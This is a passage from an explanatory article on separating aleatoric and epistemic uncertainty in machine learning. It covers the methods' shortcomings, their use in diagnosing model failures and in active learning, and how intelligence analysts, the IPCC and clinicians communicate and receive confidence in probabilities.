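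The explanations so far concern the spread between models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman also examine bias, which they count as epistemic. Their position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, shows that when a model has to learn the noise in the data as well as the average, its estimate of the noise includes its own systematic errors.

Suppose a sensor's reading y equals x² with no noise, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 6. An analyst fits a straight line to 10,000 readings. The line with the lowest squared error is y = 6x − 6.

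| x | True reading | Line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 36 | 30 | −6 |

The average squared error is 7.2. The analyst's model can represent this error only as noise around the line, so its estimate of the aleatoric variance is also 7.2. With so many readings, the position of the line is almost certain, so the average epistemic variance is only about 0.001. But the true aleatoric variance is 0, because all the error comes from using a line. Adding a curved term would remove the error, but ten million more readings would not reduce it.

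If the sensor did have noise, with a variance of 4, the line would report 11.2. In general,

reported noise = squared misfit + true noise.

Neural networks can fit curves, but they can make the same kind of mistake. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the data too closely, also keeps it from following a sharp curve. Jiménez and colleagues simulated a function that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble missed the oscillations on the left. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was far too high, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low even though its fit was worst there.

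Their second argument is that methods miss part of the variance too. If we could repeat the whole process of collecting data and training a network, the prediction would vary because the data would be different and because training starts from random weights. By the law of total variance,

total variance = average variance between training runs on the same data + variance between datasets.

A deep ensemble trains all its members on the same data, so its spread includes only the first part. An ensemble of straight lines, like the earlier ensemble of coin models, would give an epistemic variance of 0 no matter how few readings there were.

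Jiménez and colleagues estimated both parts by generating 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. The ensemble's epistemic variance was well below the total. The other methods they tried also fell short, including bootstrap ensembles, which resample the data to imitate new datasets. Exact Bayesian inference wouldn't match this reference either, nor the similar one Jürgens's group used earlier, so a gap isn't always an error, but the comparison shows which variation a method leaves out.

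### Sources that don't fit in two boxes

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources within epistemic uncertainty alone: a family of models that doesn't contain the truth, bias from regularisation and limited data, the choice of dataset, randomness in training, and a change in the data after training. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* examines the split from the perspective of statistics, which has long had names for several of these problems. The table uses the examples from earlier sections to show how some common sources appear in a typical ensemble's scores.

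| Source | Example | Where it usually appears | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A clerk records one verdict in ten wrongly | Aleatoric | Better records |
| Missing input | The fracture is visible only from the side | Aleatoric | A side view |
| Wrong family of models | A straight line for curved data | Aleatoric | A different model |
| Random training | Each run ends with different weights | Epistemic | Averaging more runs |
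| Shifted data | The clinic starts seeing children | Either score, or neither | Scans of children |

In the first row, a model would give each scan an aleatoric score of about 0.47 bits even if every scan were perfectly clear. The score correctly reflects uncertainty in the records but overstates uncertainty about the bones. The problems in the first three rows all raise the aleatoric score, which people often call irreducible, although each problem could be addressed. Shifted data are worse, because if all the networks treat a child's wrist as a small adult one, they may agree on a confident wrong answer, and neither score will be high.

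### Two words for many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that the trouble starts with the vocabulary. Researchers want to talk about how uncertain a model is, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how accurate the model is, and how much the data vary. Two words can't cover all of these. In influential papers from 2016 and 2017, they find "aleatoric uncertainty" used for at least four different quantities:

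- the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after unlimited data
- the entropy of the process that generated the training data
- the entropy of the data used to test the model
- the average entropy of the candidate models' predictions, which is the aleatoric score of the entropy split

These are equal only in special cases. With the straight line, the first is the entropy of noise with a variance of 7.2, but the sensor's readings don't vary at all for a given x.

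"Epistemic uncertainty" can likewise mean the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, the mutual information, or the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Parameters can remain uncertain even when more data would not change the predictions. For example, if a model's output depends only on α + β, data can determine the sum without determining α or β individually. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* analyses the same effect in neural networks, which have many more parameters than they need.

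Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and its losses instead. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the act that looks best under the current belief, as in the general form of the split. But they then consider how much a particular set of new data would lower that expected loss, given how the model learns and how the data are collected, rather than how much being told p would lower it.

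If either mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss under belief C about a scan is 0.5 before any doctor has looked. The table shows the reduction expected from further verdicts under the same belief.

| Further verdicts | Expected reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.227 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 |

The last row is the epistemic score for this loss. A clinic that can get only one more opinion should use the first row. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend paying less attention to the split into reducible and irreducible parts, which depends on unlimited data, and more to the effect of data that someone might actually collect.

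Like mutual information, these figures are estimates based on the belief, and they can be far off for a particular scan. Unlimited verdicts will bring no reduction if the scan is truly ambiguous, and a reduction of 0.5 if it clearly shows a fracture.

Mutual information has still worked well for choosing which examples to label. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues describe, using it led to better choices than using total entropy, even though total entropy estimated the long-run gain more accurately. They suggest that mutual information is a better estimate of what can be learned about the parameters from the next label, which is mainly what matters when choosing examples one at a time. They support this explanation with two simple models and don't claim that it holds everywhere.

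The replacement requires someone to specify the losses and to predict the new data with a model that may be wrong. It also wouldn't help the analyst who fitted a straight line, because the variance of 7.2 is still irreducible by this definition if the learning method only fits lines. But the analyst has to name the method, so readers can see that another method might do better. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a model's uncertainty is no substitute for checking its predictions against outside data, and such a check would immediately show that the line is wrong.

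### What defenders can still claim

These tests have not refuted the concepts themselves. For an exact Bayesian with the right prior, the epistemic score falls as data arrive and the aleatoric score stays the same on average, as the definitions require. The failures come from approximate posteriors, small ensembles, wrong model families and the use of one name for several quantities.

Defenders can also point to the ImageNet ensemble of de Jong and colleagues, whose epistemic score followed the amount of data and barely changed with label noise. This was a success on a large dataset with the standard formula, but it required training several large networks from scratch, which few users can do. The ensemble's aleatoric score also followed the amount of data nearly as closely, so a high aleatoric score did not prove that more data would be useless.

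De Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole test sets, and acknowledge that good averages don't guarantee good scores for single images. A doctor deciding whether to order a side view of one patient's wrist needs a good score for that patient's image. De Jong and colleagues conclude that separated scores "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" in high-stakes settings. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating the epistemic score as a lower limit on what better data or models could remove. This is good advice for ensembles, because their epistemic scores leave out bias and the variation between datasets. It is less safe for evidential networks, because the user's choice of penalty can make their epistemic scores too high as easily as too low.

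## Using the components and the prior to diagnose failures

A clinic whose model misreads scans can label more scans, take better ones, give its doctors clearer labelling instructions, or have the model decline difficult cases. Each option takes time and money, and a low accuracy figure doesn't show which one will help. Hullman named debugging as one use of second-order predictions when she defended them. In principle, the aleatoric and epistemic scores should show which repair is needed, and a prior gives an engineer something to check before there are any errors.

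### The repair that each score suggests

A high epistemic score means the model hasn't learned p for inputs of that kind, so it needs more labelled examples, or different ones. A high aleatoric score suggests that more examples of the same kind won't help. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a rule for a whole data set. Collecting more labelled cases is more promising if epistemic uncertainty makes up most of the total, and measuring more about each case is more promising if aleatoric uncertainty does. For the clinic, the choice might be between labelling more ankle scans and adding a side view.

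If there is no better input, the clinic can still improve the labels or pass the case to a person. Comparing two doctors' labels for each scan helps with this choice. If the doctors nearly always agree about the scans with high aleatoric scores, those scans contain information the model isn't using, so the fault is in the model rather than in the scans or the labelling instructions.

Separate scores add little when the only aim is to avoid errors by abstaining, because either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong answer. In the benchmark included with the software library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), models could decline to classify the ImageNet photographs with the highest total uncertainty. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, and evidential networks did consistently worse.

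*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who also wants to limit avoidable loss, the part of the loss that someone who knew p would not incur. It proves that the best rule for this user is to decline cases where a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties is high. Separate estimates of the two should therefore help, but current ones hardly do. On two data sets where they could have made a difference, combining a method's two estimates closed only 4% and 9% of the gap between using the better estimate alone and the best possible result.

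### Correcting a model's concepts

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) tested the scores by intervening. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, which are features people can understand, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and the label is the overall sentiment.

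Five small networks predict each concept, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic score. A separate output provides the aleatoric score. For the restaurant reviews, this output is trained on annotators' "unknown" labels. In one version of the model, the aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the share of annotators who chose "unknown", while the epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the model's errors.

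These are only correlations, so Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced the five highest-scoring concept predictions with their true values. The table shows how much the accuracy of the final label rose.

| Data | Ranked by epistemic score | Ranked by aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.1 points | 19.1 points |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 6.4 points | 18.7 points |

Corrections help most where uncertainty is supposedly irreducible. This fits the usual advice, because a person who supplies the true value of a concept is adding an input, just as a side view does. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree most about concepts that strongly influence the label, while the networks' predictions differ on rare cases that matter less.

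However, these figures are hard to accept. The models in the main results already classify about 90% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, so no correction could add 19 points. CEBaB has only four concepts, so correcting five per review would correct all of them under either ranking, and the gains would be equal. Either the experiment used a different model or a different way of ranking, or the numbers are wrong. The experiment also had only two runs on SST-2 and one on CEBaB, and the results table has no figure for correcting concepts at random.

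Mukherjee and colleagues also divided the restaurant reviews into four groups at the median of each score and recommended an action for each.

| Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Accuracy | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Automate |
| High | Low | 56.6% | Collect training data |
| Low | High | 85.7% | Ask a person to review |
| High | High | 65.3% | Abstain |

The epistemic score is useful for finding errors here, but the reviews recommended for human checking are the ones the model classified best. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that people may legitimately disagree about such reviews even when the model is right. That is a good reason to consult someone if the answer could be contested, but a person hired to catch mistakes would find more of them among the reviews with high epistemic scores. The experiment didn't test whether adding training data like the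 reviews in the second row would have fixed the errors.

### Telling ambiguous faces from damaged pictures

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to recognise emotions in the FER+ pictures of faces. They compared the aleatoric score with annotators' disagreement, and tested whether the epistemic score could detect pictures that they had blurred, covered or otherwise damaged.

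Each score was only slightly better than the other at its own task. The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with disagreement, compared with 0.59 for the epistemic score. For detecting damage, where 0.5 is chance, the epistemic score averaged 0.60 and the aleatoric score 0.59.

Inoshita and Ueno then used the scores to choose an action. Their system rejects a picture if its epistemic score is high. Otherwise, it reports the emotion as ambiguous if the aleatoric score is high and gives a normal answer if it is low. With the threshold set to reject 70% of damaged pictures, the system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces. Rejecting pictures by a single network's confidence kept 9.8%.

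This is an improvement of about 1.8 times, but both methods did worse than chance, since rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The ambiguous faces tended to have higher epistemic scores than the damaged pictures, so a threshold on that score removed them first. On Inoshita and Ueno's overall measure of this trade-off, the epistemic score (0.42) and confidence (0.38) were also below the chance level of 0.5.

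The epistemic score did better on 176 pictures that didn't show faces, with a detection score of 0.75. But it barely reacted to faces from another collection, where its detection score was 0.54. Inoshita and Ueno call this desirable because the change was mild, but the error rate doubled from about 14% to 29%, and a user would want a warning about that. They also acknowledge that ordinary confidence is better when the goal is only to decline likely errors.

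### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, developers train a model on a few labelled examples, use its uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, and retrain it. This directly tests the advice to collect data where epistemic uncertainty is high.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained image generators whose output has known label probabilities, so they could calculate a classifier's epistemic error exactly, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its prediction from those probabilities. On small images based on ImageNet, labelling the images with the largest epistemic error raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as labelling those with the highest predictive entropy. It also took 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. On an easier set of cats, dogs and wild animals, all the selection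 methods ended at about 97–98% accuracy.

Khorasani and colleagues explain the gain by saying that entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty. But the average aleatoric entropy of the ImageNet-based images was only about 0.10 nats (0.14 bits), which is tiny for a problem with a thousand classes. A more likely reason is that the exact score compares each prediction with the true probabilities, so it identifies images on which the model is confidently wrong. An engineer who doesn't know those probabilities can't calculate the score.

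Even knowing the true avoidable loss may not help in choosing what to label. Paplhám and colleagues used real images with several labels each, so they could approximate this loss and label the images where it was highest. Across five collections, the median result was 0.2% worse than labelling images at random when the models trained on all the labels, and 4.0% worse when they trained on one label per image. For estimating ages from faces, it was 2.8% and 7.5% better, respectively. In both settings, choosing images by standard scores such as predictive entropy generally worked better.

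A label is valuable because it improves the model's predictions on other cases. If one patient's wrist is unlike any other, the model may be badly wrong about it, but labeling that scan would improve few other predictions. The ideal score for a candidate is therefore the expected reduction in error over all cases, but calculating it exactly would require retraining the model for every possible label of every candidate.

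Hofman and colleagues tested scores that engineers can calculate in practice, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 per round. Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on both tabular data and CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which chooses examples whose two most likely labels have the closest probabilities. Most methods didn't even beat an ordinary network with random labelling. Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is useful because it is high near the boundary between labels, where the model learns most from new examples.

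In the experiments described by Bickford Smith and colleagues, by contrast, choosing by mutual information worked better than choosing by total entropy. The form of the epistemic score may explain some of the difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that an epistemic score based on zero-one loss, where every wrong label has a loss of 1, gave the best results on all the data sets it shows. That score is zero when the candidate models agree on the most likely label, as with the patient whose p was certain to be above 0.6.

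In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober and Diethe (2025) argue that BatchBALD, a popular method for choosing many examples at once, can confuse epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They replaced its calculation over possible labels with one over predicted probabilities, whose uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Their version performed better and was faster to compute.

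### Inputs far from the training data

A high epistemic score may also indicate that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Hofman and colleagues tested whether networks trained on ImageNet could detect that pictures of textures and of wild plants and animals were unfamiliar. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network. Evidential networks were among the worst, although they were supposed to be especially good at this task.

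Recognising unfamiliar inputs and finding avoidable errors are different tasks. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, the best detector compares how common an input is among unfamiliar cases and among familiar ones, regardless of its label. An X-ray with a coloured border, for example, is unfamiliar but no harder to read. They ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well each detected unfamiliar images and by how well each found avoidable loss. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images looked similar to the familiar ones, and 0.04 when they looked very different. A team that needs a detector should therefore test how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, and not assume that it also finds avoidable errors.

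The opposite failure is a confident error far from the data. In the earlier logistic regression with two candidate slopes, the predictions at x = 2 were 73% and 98%, which gives an epistemic variance of 0.016. At x = 20, far beyond any training example, both predictions exceed 99.99% and the variance is almost zero. The two slopes differ in size but have the same sign, so their predictions converge far from the data. Epistemic variance rises with distance only if the posterior still allows opposite predictions. A separate measure of distance from the training data, such as the Mahalanobis method, doesn't depend on differences between the candidates' predictions.

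Hofman and colleagues also tracked epistemic and aleatoric scores over a continuous stream of data in which the inputs suddenly moved to a new region. The epistemic score rose briefly, then fell as the model received examples from that region. The aleatoric score stayed high because the labels there were noisy. An engineer watching both scores could tell that waiting for more data had reduced the epistemic uncertainty but wouldn't fix the noise in the labels.

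### Checking a prior before the data arrive

A prior can be wrong in ways that are hard to see from its parameters. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values for the model from the prior, uses them to simulate data, and looks for absurd results. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) describes comparing such simulations with reference values from domain knowledge. The analyst shouldn't tune the prior to make the simulations match the observed data, because the analysis would then use those data twice.

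*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) includes this check in an analysis of human exposure to fine particles in the air. Suppose an analyst models the logarithm of the concentration, in micrograms per cubic metre, and gives its average a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. With this seemingly cautious prior, the typical concentration is above 22,000 micrograms in 16% of the simulations, far beyond severe city smog. In about 2%, the particles weigh more than the air they float in. The wide intercept prior for logistic regression fails just as clearly, because about 78% of the simulated coins land the same way ten times in a row.

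After fitting the model, the analyst can simulate from the posterior instead and compare the results with the data. *VMC* (2024), which presents a tool for drawing such comparisons, works through an example with the same air-pollution data. The measured concentrations were skewed, but the first model's predictions weren't. This fault was in the model, though not necessarily in the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says that there is no general way to choose which checks to run, but that a few direct ones are a good safeguard against gross errors.

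### Conflict between the prior and the data

A prior may produce plausible simulations and still be wrong about the case at hand. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed a test for this that measures how surprising the observed data would have been under the prior. For a coin, the data can be summarized by the number of heads, and the test adds up the prior probabilities of all counts no more probable than the observed one.

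Under a Beta(10, 10) prior, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 heads in 10 tosses is 44%, so that result does not conflict with the prior. For ten tails, the probability is 0.9%, which suggests that the prior was too confident that the coin was roughly fair. The epistemic score does not reveal this conflict, because the standard deviation of p falls from 0.11 to 0.08 after ten tails, which indicates greater certainty.

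The test can't detect a problem with belief C, because a uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 10 equally probable. It also assumes that the tosses are independent with a constant p. If five heads come first and then five tails, the count looks ordinary, but p may have changed. Evans and Moshonov therefore recommend checking the model before concluding that the prior is wrong.

### Checking the calculation and the choice of prior

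Even with a good prior, the software may calculate the wrong posterior. Simulation-based calibration tests this in four steps:

1. Draw a value of p from the prior.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Run the software on the simulated data to get a posterior.
4. Record where the true value falls within that posterior.

Over many repetitions, the true value of p should fall in each tenth of the posterior a tenth of the time, because the correct posterior is the distribution of p among all simulations with the same data, as with the coins from the mint.

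Suppose a bug makes the software count every toss twice. With a uniform prior and ten tosses, its 90% intervals contain the true p only about 77% of the time, and the true value falls in the tails of the posterior too often. Variational inference can produce intervals that miss even more often. In the earlier example with two correlated weights, the approximation has only 19% of the true variance, so its 90% intervals contain the true weight only about 53% of the time.

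The test doesn't check whether the prior is sensible, because the simulated data come from that same prior. It also requires fitting the model many times, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors, as in the coin example, and can show which estimates depend on the choice of prior. Suppose 30% of the clinic's 990 wrist scans and 30% of its 10 ankle scans show fractures, and the model treats the groups separately. Changing the prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(10, 10) leaves the wrist estimate at about 30% but raises the ankle estimate from 33% to 43%. Only the ankle estimate needs more labeled scans or a warning that it depends on the prior.

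### Would held-out error find the same faults?

An engineer could reasonably ask why uncertainty components and priors are needed to diagnose failures. The usual approach is to measure the model's error on held-out labelled cases, separately for groups such as wrists and ankles. The engineer can also retrain with half the data to see whether the amount matters, or run an ablation, which removes one part of the system to see what it contributes. These tests measure how a change affects the error, whereas a high epistemic score only predicts that more data will help. The objection is strong because the scores do a poor job of separating the sources of uncertainty.

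Held-out loss doesn't show how much of the loss is avoidable. Khorasani and colleagues could measure this on their animal images, where the lowest possible loss was 0.012 nats. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the avoidable loss fell from 0.160 to 0.026 for one network, ResNet-18, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for another, ViT-B-16. They argue that a flat loss curve can hide this kind of continued learning.

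The reported figures suggest that the unavoidable part of the loss would hide little here. Even with 40,000 images, about two thirds of ResNet-18's loss was still avoidable. Adding the two parts gives total held-out losses of 0.038 for the first network and 0.129 for the second. An engineer comparing these totals would see that the second network could do better, without knowing the lowest possible loss.

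Held-out tests are less useful when labels are missing or scarce. If the clinic starts seeing children, it can't measure the error on their scans until doctors have labelled some, but it can compute an epistemic score or a distance measure for the first child's scan. Ten ankle scans are too few to split into training and test sets, but a conflict test or a sensitivity analysis can use all ten, and a prior predictive check needs no data.

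Some faults also barely affect held-out error. The software that counts every toss twice predicts 32% after 3 heads in 10, instead of 33%. No realistic test on single outcomes would detect that difference, but the reported variance is little more than half what it should be. This error matters to anyone who uses the variance to decide whether to gather more data, and simulation-based calibration detects it easily.

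When a fault in the data is suspected, it makes sense to use the scores to choose a repair and then test it on a small scale. The clinic could label fifty more ankle scans, or take side views of fifty patients, and measure whether its error rate on held-out cases drops. Active-learning benchmarks already test the effect of extra labels this way. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of better inputs, but they supplied the true values of concepts that annotators often couldn't determine from the text. A real reviewer might not be able to supply those values either.

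## Communicating how firm a probability is

An engineer can calculate the variance of a model's belief directly, but most people who use a forecast see only what the forecaster wrote, often a single number such as "50%". That number is enough for someone who has to make a single decision immediately, because only the mean of the belief matters for that decision.

A reader who has their own evidence needs more than the probability. For example, a doctor might be told "50%" and then learn that a colleague who looked at the same scan called for a cast. She can't tell from "50%" alone how far to raise her estimate, because that depends on whether the report expresses belief A, B or C.

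Readers who can delay a decision also need to know how far new information might shift the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the search for Osama bin Laden as an example. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. When officials first raised the possibility in autumn 2010, President Obama asked them to find out more. By spring 2011 they had run out of ways to do so, and Obama ordered the raid. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed was how much the estimate could still shift with further investigation.

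### Two official ways to report two things

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. One of its working groups once relied mainly on likelihood, while another combined the two, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out common rules.

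The likelihood scale has seven terms for ranges of probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Readers should not interpret it as a probability. Authors normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't have to state the confidence. "About as likely as not" covers 33–66%, but authors must not use it to express a lack of knowledge. This rule separates belief A from B and C.

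The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets different rules for US intelligence analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts choose from seven likelihood ranges, such as "roughly even chance" for 45–55%. They may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, such as the quality of the sources and their own understanding of the topic, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

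The ban is meant to prevent confusion. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is likely but the evidence is thin, or that an attack probably isn't likely. A short study by the National Intelligence University mentions questions from senior readers that revealed this confusion.

A clinic that followed each set of rules might describe two patients like this:

| Rules | Belief A | Belief B |
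|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "It is about as likely as not that the patient needs a cast." | "There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether the patient needs a cast. A side view could show a fracture or rule one out." |
| ICD 203 | "There is a roughly even chance that the patient needs a cast. We have high confidence in this judgment, because many doctors have read the scan and they are evenly split." | "There is a roughly even chance that the patient needs a cast. We have low confidence in this judgment, because nobody has taken a side view." |

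Both sets of rules distinguish A from B, but the IPCC's rules leave out the number for B. This keeps readers from mistaking ignorance for a finding, since someone may quote "a roughly even chance" without the sentence that follows it. But a doctor who has to decide today still needs the 50% to compare expected losses, so the intelligence rules, which include it, are more useful to her.

B and C would both be rated "low" on either confidence scale, so the explanation has to distinguish them. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding, and ODNI asks analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, the indicators that would change it.

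### "I'm 50% sure" and "there's a 50% chance"

Everyday English may already mark the difference. The behavioural researchers Craig Fox, Gülden Ülkümen and colleagues argue that "I am 70% sure" signals uncertainty about what the speaker knows, while "there is a 70% chance" signals uncertainty about how things will turn out. It sounds natural to say "there's a 50% chance of heads" about a coin toss, and "I'm 50% sure" that "kichwa" is Swahili for "head", where the "I" allows that someone else may know the answer.

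By this convention, a doctor with belief A would say "there's a 50% chance that she needs a cast", and one with belief B would say "I'm only 50% sure that she needs a cast". A doctor with belief C would combine the two and say "I'd say there's a 50% chance, but I'm not sure of that figure."

The wording also matters when a language model is the speaker. *Rel-A.I* (2024), a study of how people rely on such models, compared "I'm certain it's..." with "It's certain it's..." in early experiments and found that the two differed significantly in meaning. Because the word "I" also makes a model seem more human, it was hard to tell whether people reacted to that word or to the kind of uncertainty, and *Rel-A.I* left the question for later work. So a developer who adopts the convention may change how human the model seems as well as what it expresses.

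### Officials who receive a probability and a confidence level

In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance that most analysts thought was well founded. They propose replacing the single label with three separate statements:

- how reliable the evidence is, meaning how little the judgment depends on the analyst's prior
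- how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability
- how much new information could change it

Reasonable people can disagree widely about a probability even when no new information will change the estimate. When a doctor holds belief B, reasonable people could disagree widely whether or not a side view is available, but the estimate could change substantially only if one is.

Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College to find out whether decision-makers use such statements. Each official read three scenarios, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and one of two versions of each confidence statement, chosen at random. The officials then rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including ones about whether to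 approve the action and whether to gather more information first.

All three kinds of confidence affected the ratings independently of the probability. Disagreement and possible new information had statistically significant effects on approval of the action, and the effect of reliability was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Possible new information affected willingness to delay at least twice as much as it affected any other rating. The table shows the average willingness to delay.

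| | New information could change the estimate | New information is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When analysts largely agreed, the prospect of new information raised willingness to delay by 0.88 points, or about half a standard deviation. We would expect this from people who understand the value of information. The result in the top right cell is harder to justify, because the officials still wanted to wait when they were unlikely to learn much by waiting. Perhaps they hoped the analysts would resolve their disagreement, or wanted political cover.

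In a second survey, 1,000 people without special training forecast political events and rated their own confidence in all three ways. They gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time, and the differences varied consistently with the question. For example, they thought estimates of whether Congress would pass gun control legislation were especially unlikely to change. Ordinary people can therefore tell the three apart, although the survey doesn't show whether their ratings were right. The officials' scenarios were hypothetical and had no correct answers, so that experiment can't show whether the extra statements improve decisions.

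### A low-confidence label beside a forecast

An experiment with payoffs comes closer to testing this. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) showed people a forecast's distribution together with the forecaster's confidence in it. The public generally took the confidence into account. Jessica Hullman, whose post defended second-order predictions, was a co-author. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) repeated the test with forecasts that extend over time.

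In their first experiment, 296 people played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with a high risk of fire. Each chart showed a wind forecast as a line with a band around it, and participants chose whether to switch the circuit off in case the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. Some charts also stated that the forecasters had high or low confidence. A correct choice earned 5 cents, switching off cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. Under these payments, switching off is the better choice whenever the chance of dangerous wind is above 35%.

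The low-confidence label made people more likely to switch off when the risk was 25%, and less likely to do so when it was 50% or 75%. The high-confidence label made little difference except at 95%. People who changed their choice because of the low-confidence label reduced their expected bonus by 2 cents at 25%, 3 cents at 50% and 8 cents at 75%. The outcomes matched the charted risk, so the best policy in this game was to ignore the label.

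Outside the game, the reaction could make sense, because someone who doubts a forecast should move towards the rate of dangerous wind they would otherwise expect. But no single rate explains both shifts, since it would have to be above 35% to justify switching off at a forecast of 25%, and below 35% to justify staying on at 75%. Different participants may have had different rates in mind, or the label may have made people less decisive. Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much a confidence label should change a rational decision. A forecaster who adds a label without explaining it leaves readers to guess how much to adjust for it.

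### Whether admitting doubt reduces trust

Experts and journalists have long assumed that admitting uncertainty undermines trust, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in five experiments, including a preregistered replication. People who saw the uncertainty expressed in numbers became less confident in the figure, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source, according to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*. The small losses of trust that did occur came mostly from uncertainty expressed in words.

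This favours giving a numerical range over calling a figure "uncertain". The experiments were about published facts and statistics, so they don't show how people react to a range around a probability, which is less familiar to readers.

### People who see a model's uncertainty

Very few studies show people aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. The closest is a survey of 136 US clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The clinicians imagined an AI system that prescribes drugs and passes a case to them because its confidence is low. The survey gave two scenarios, without using either term. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, the system's training data contained few similar patients, which is epistemic uncertainty.

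About 60% said the scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have treated them the same way. The table shows the two most relevant answers on what the screen should display.

| Display | Several drugs are defensible | Few similar patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with the system's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

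Many clinicians would therefore want a system that lacks relevant experience to withhold its recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues had predicted this, because doctors tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it's wrong. But more than a third of the clinicians still wanted to see the options.

The survey recorded stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, and no one made a decision about a patient. The clinicians read a plain reason for the low confidence instead of two scores. A real system would have to work out which reason applied, but the usual scores often rise and fall together whatever the source of uncertainty. The survey therefore supports telling clinicians the reason if the system can identify it reliably.

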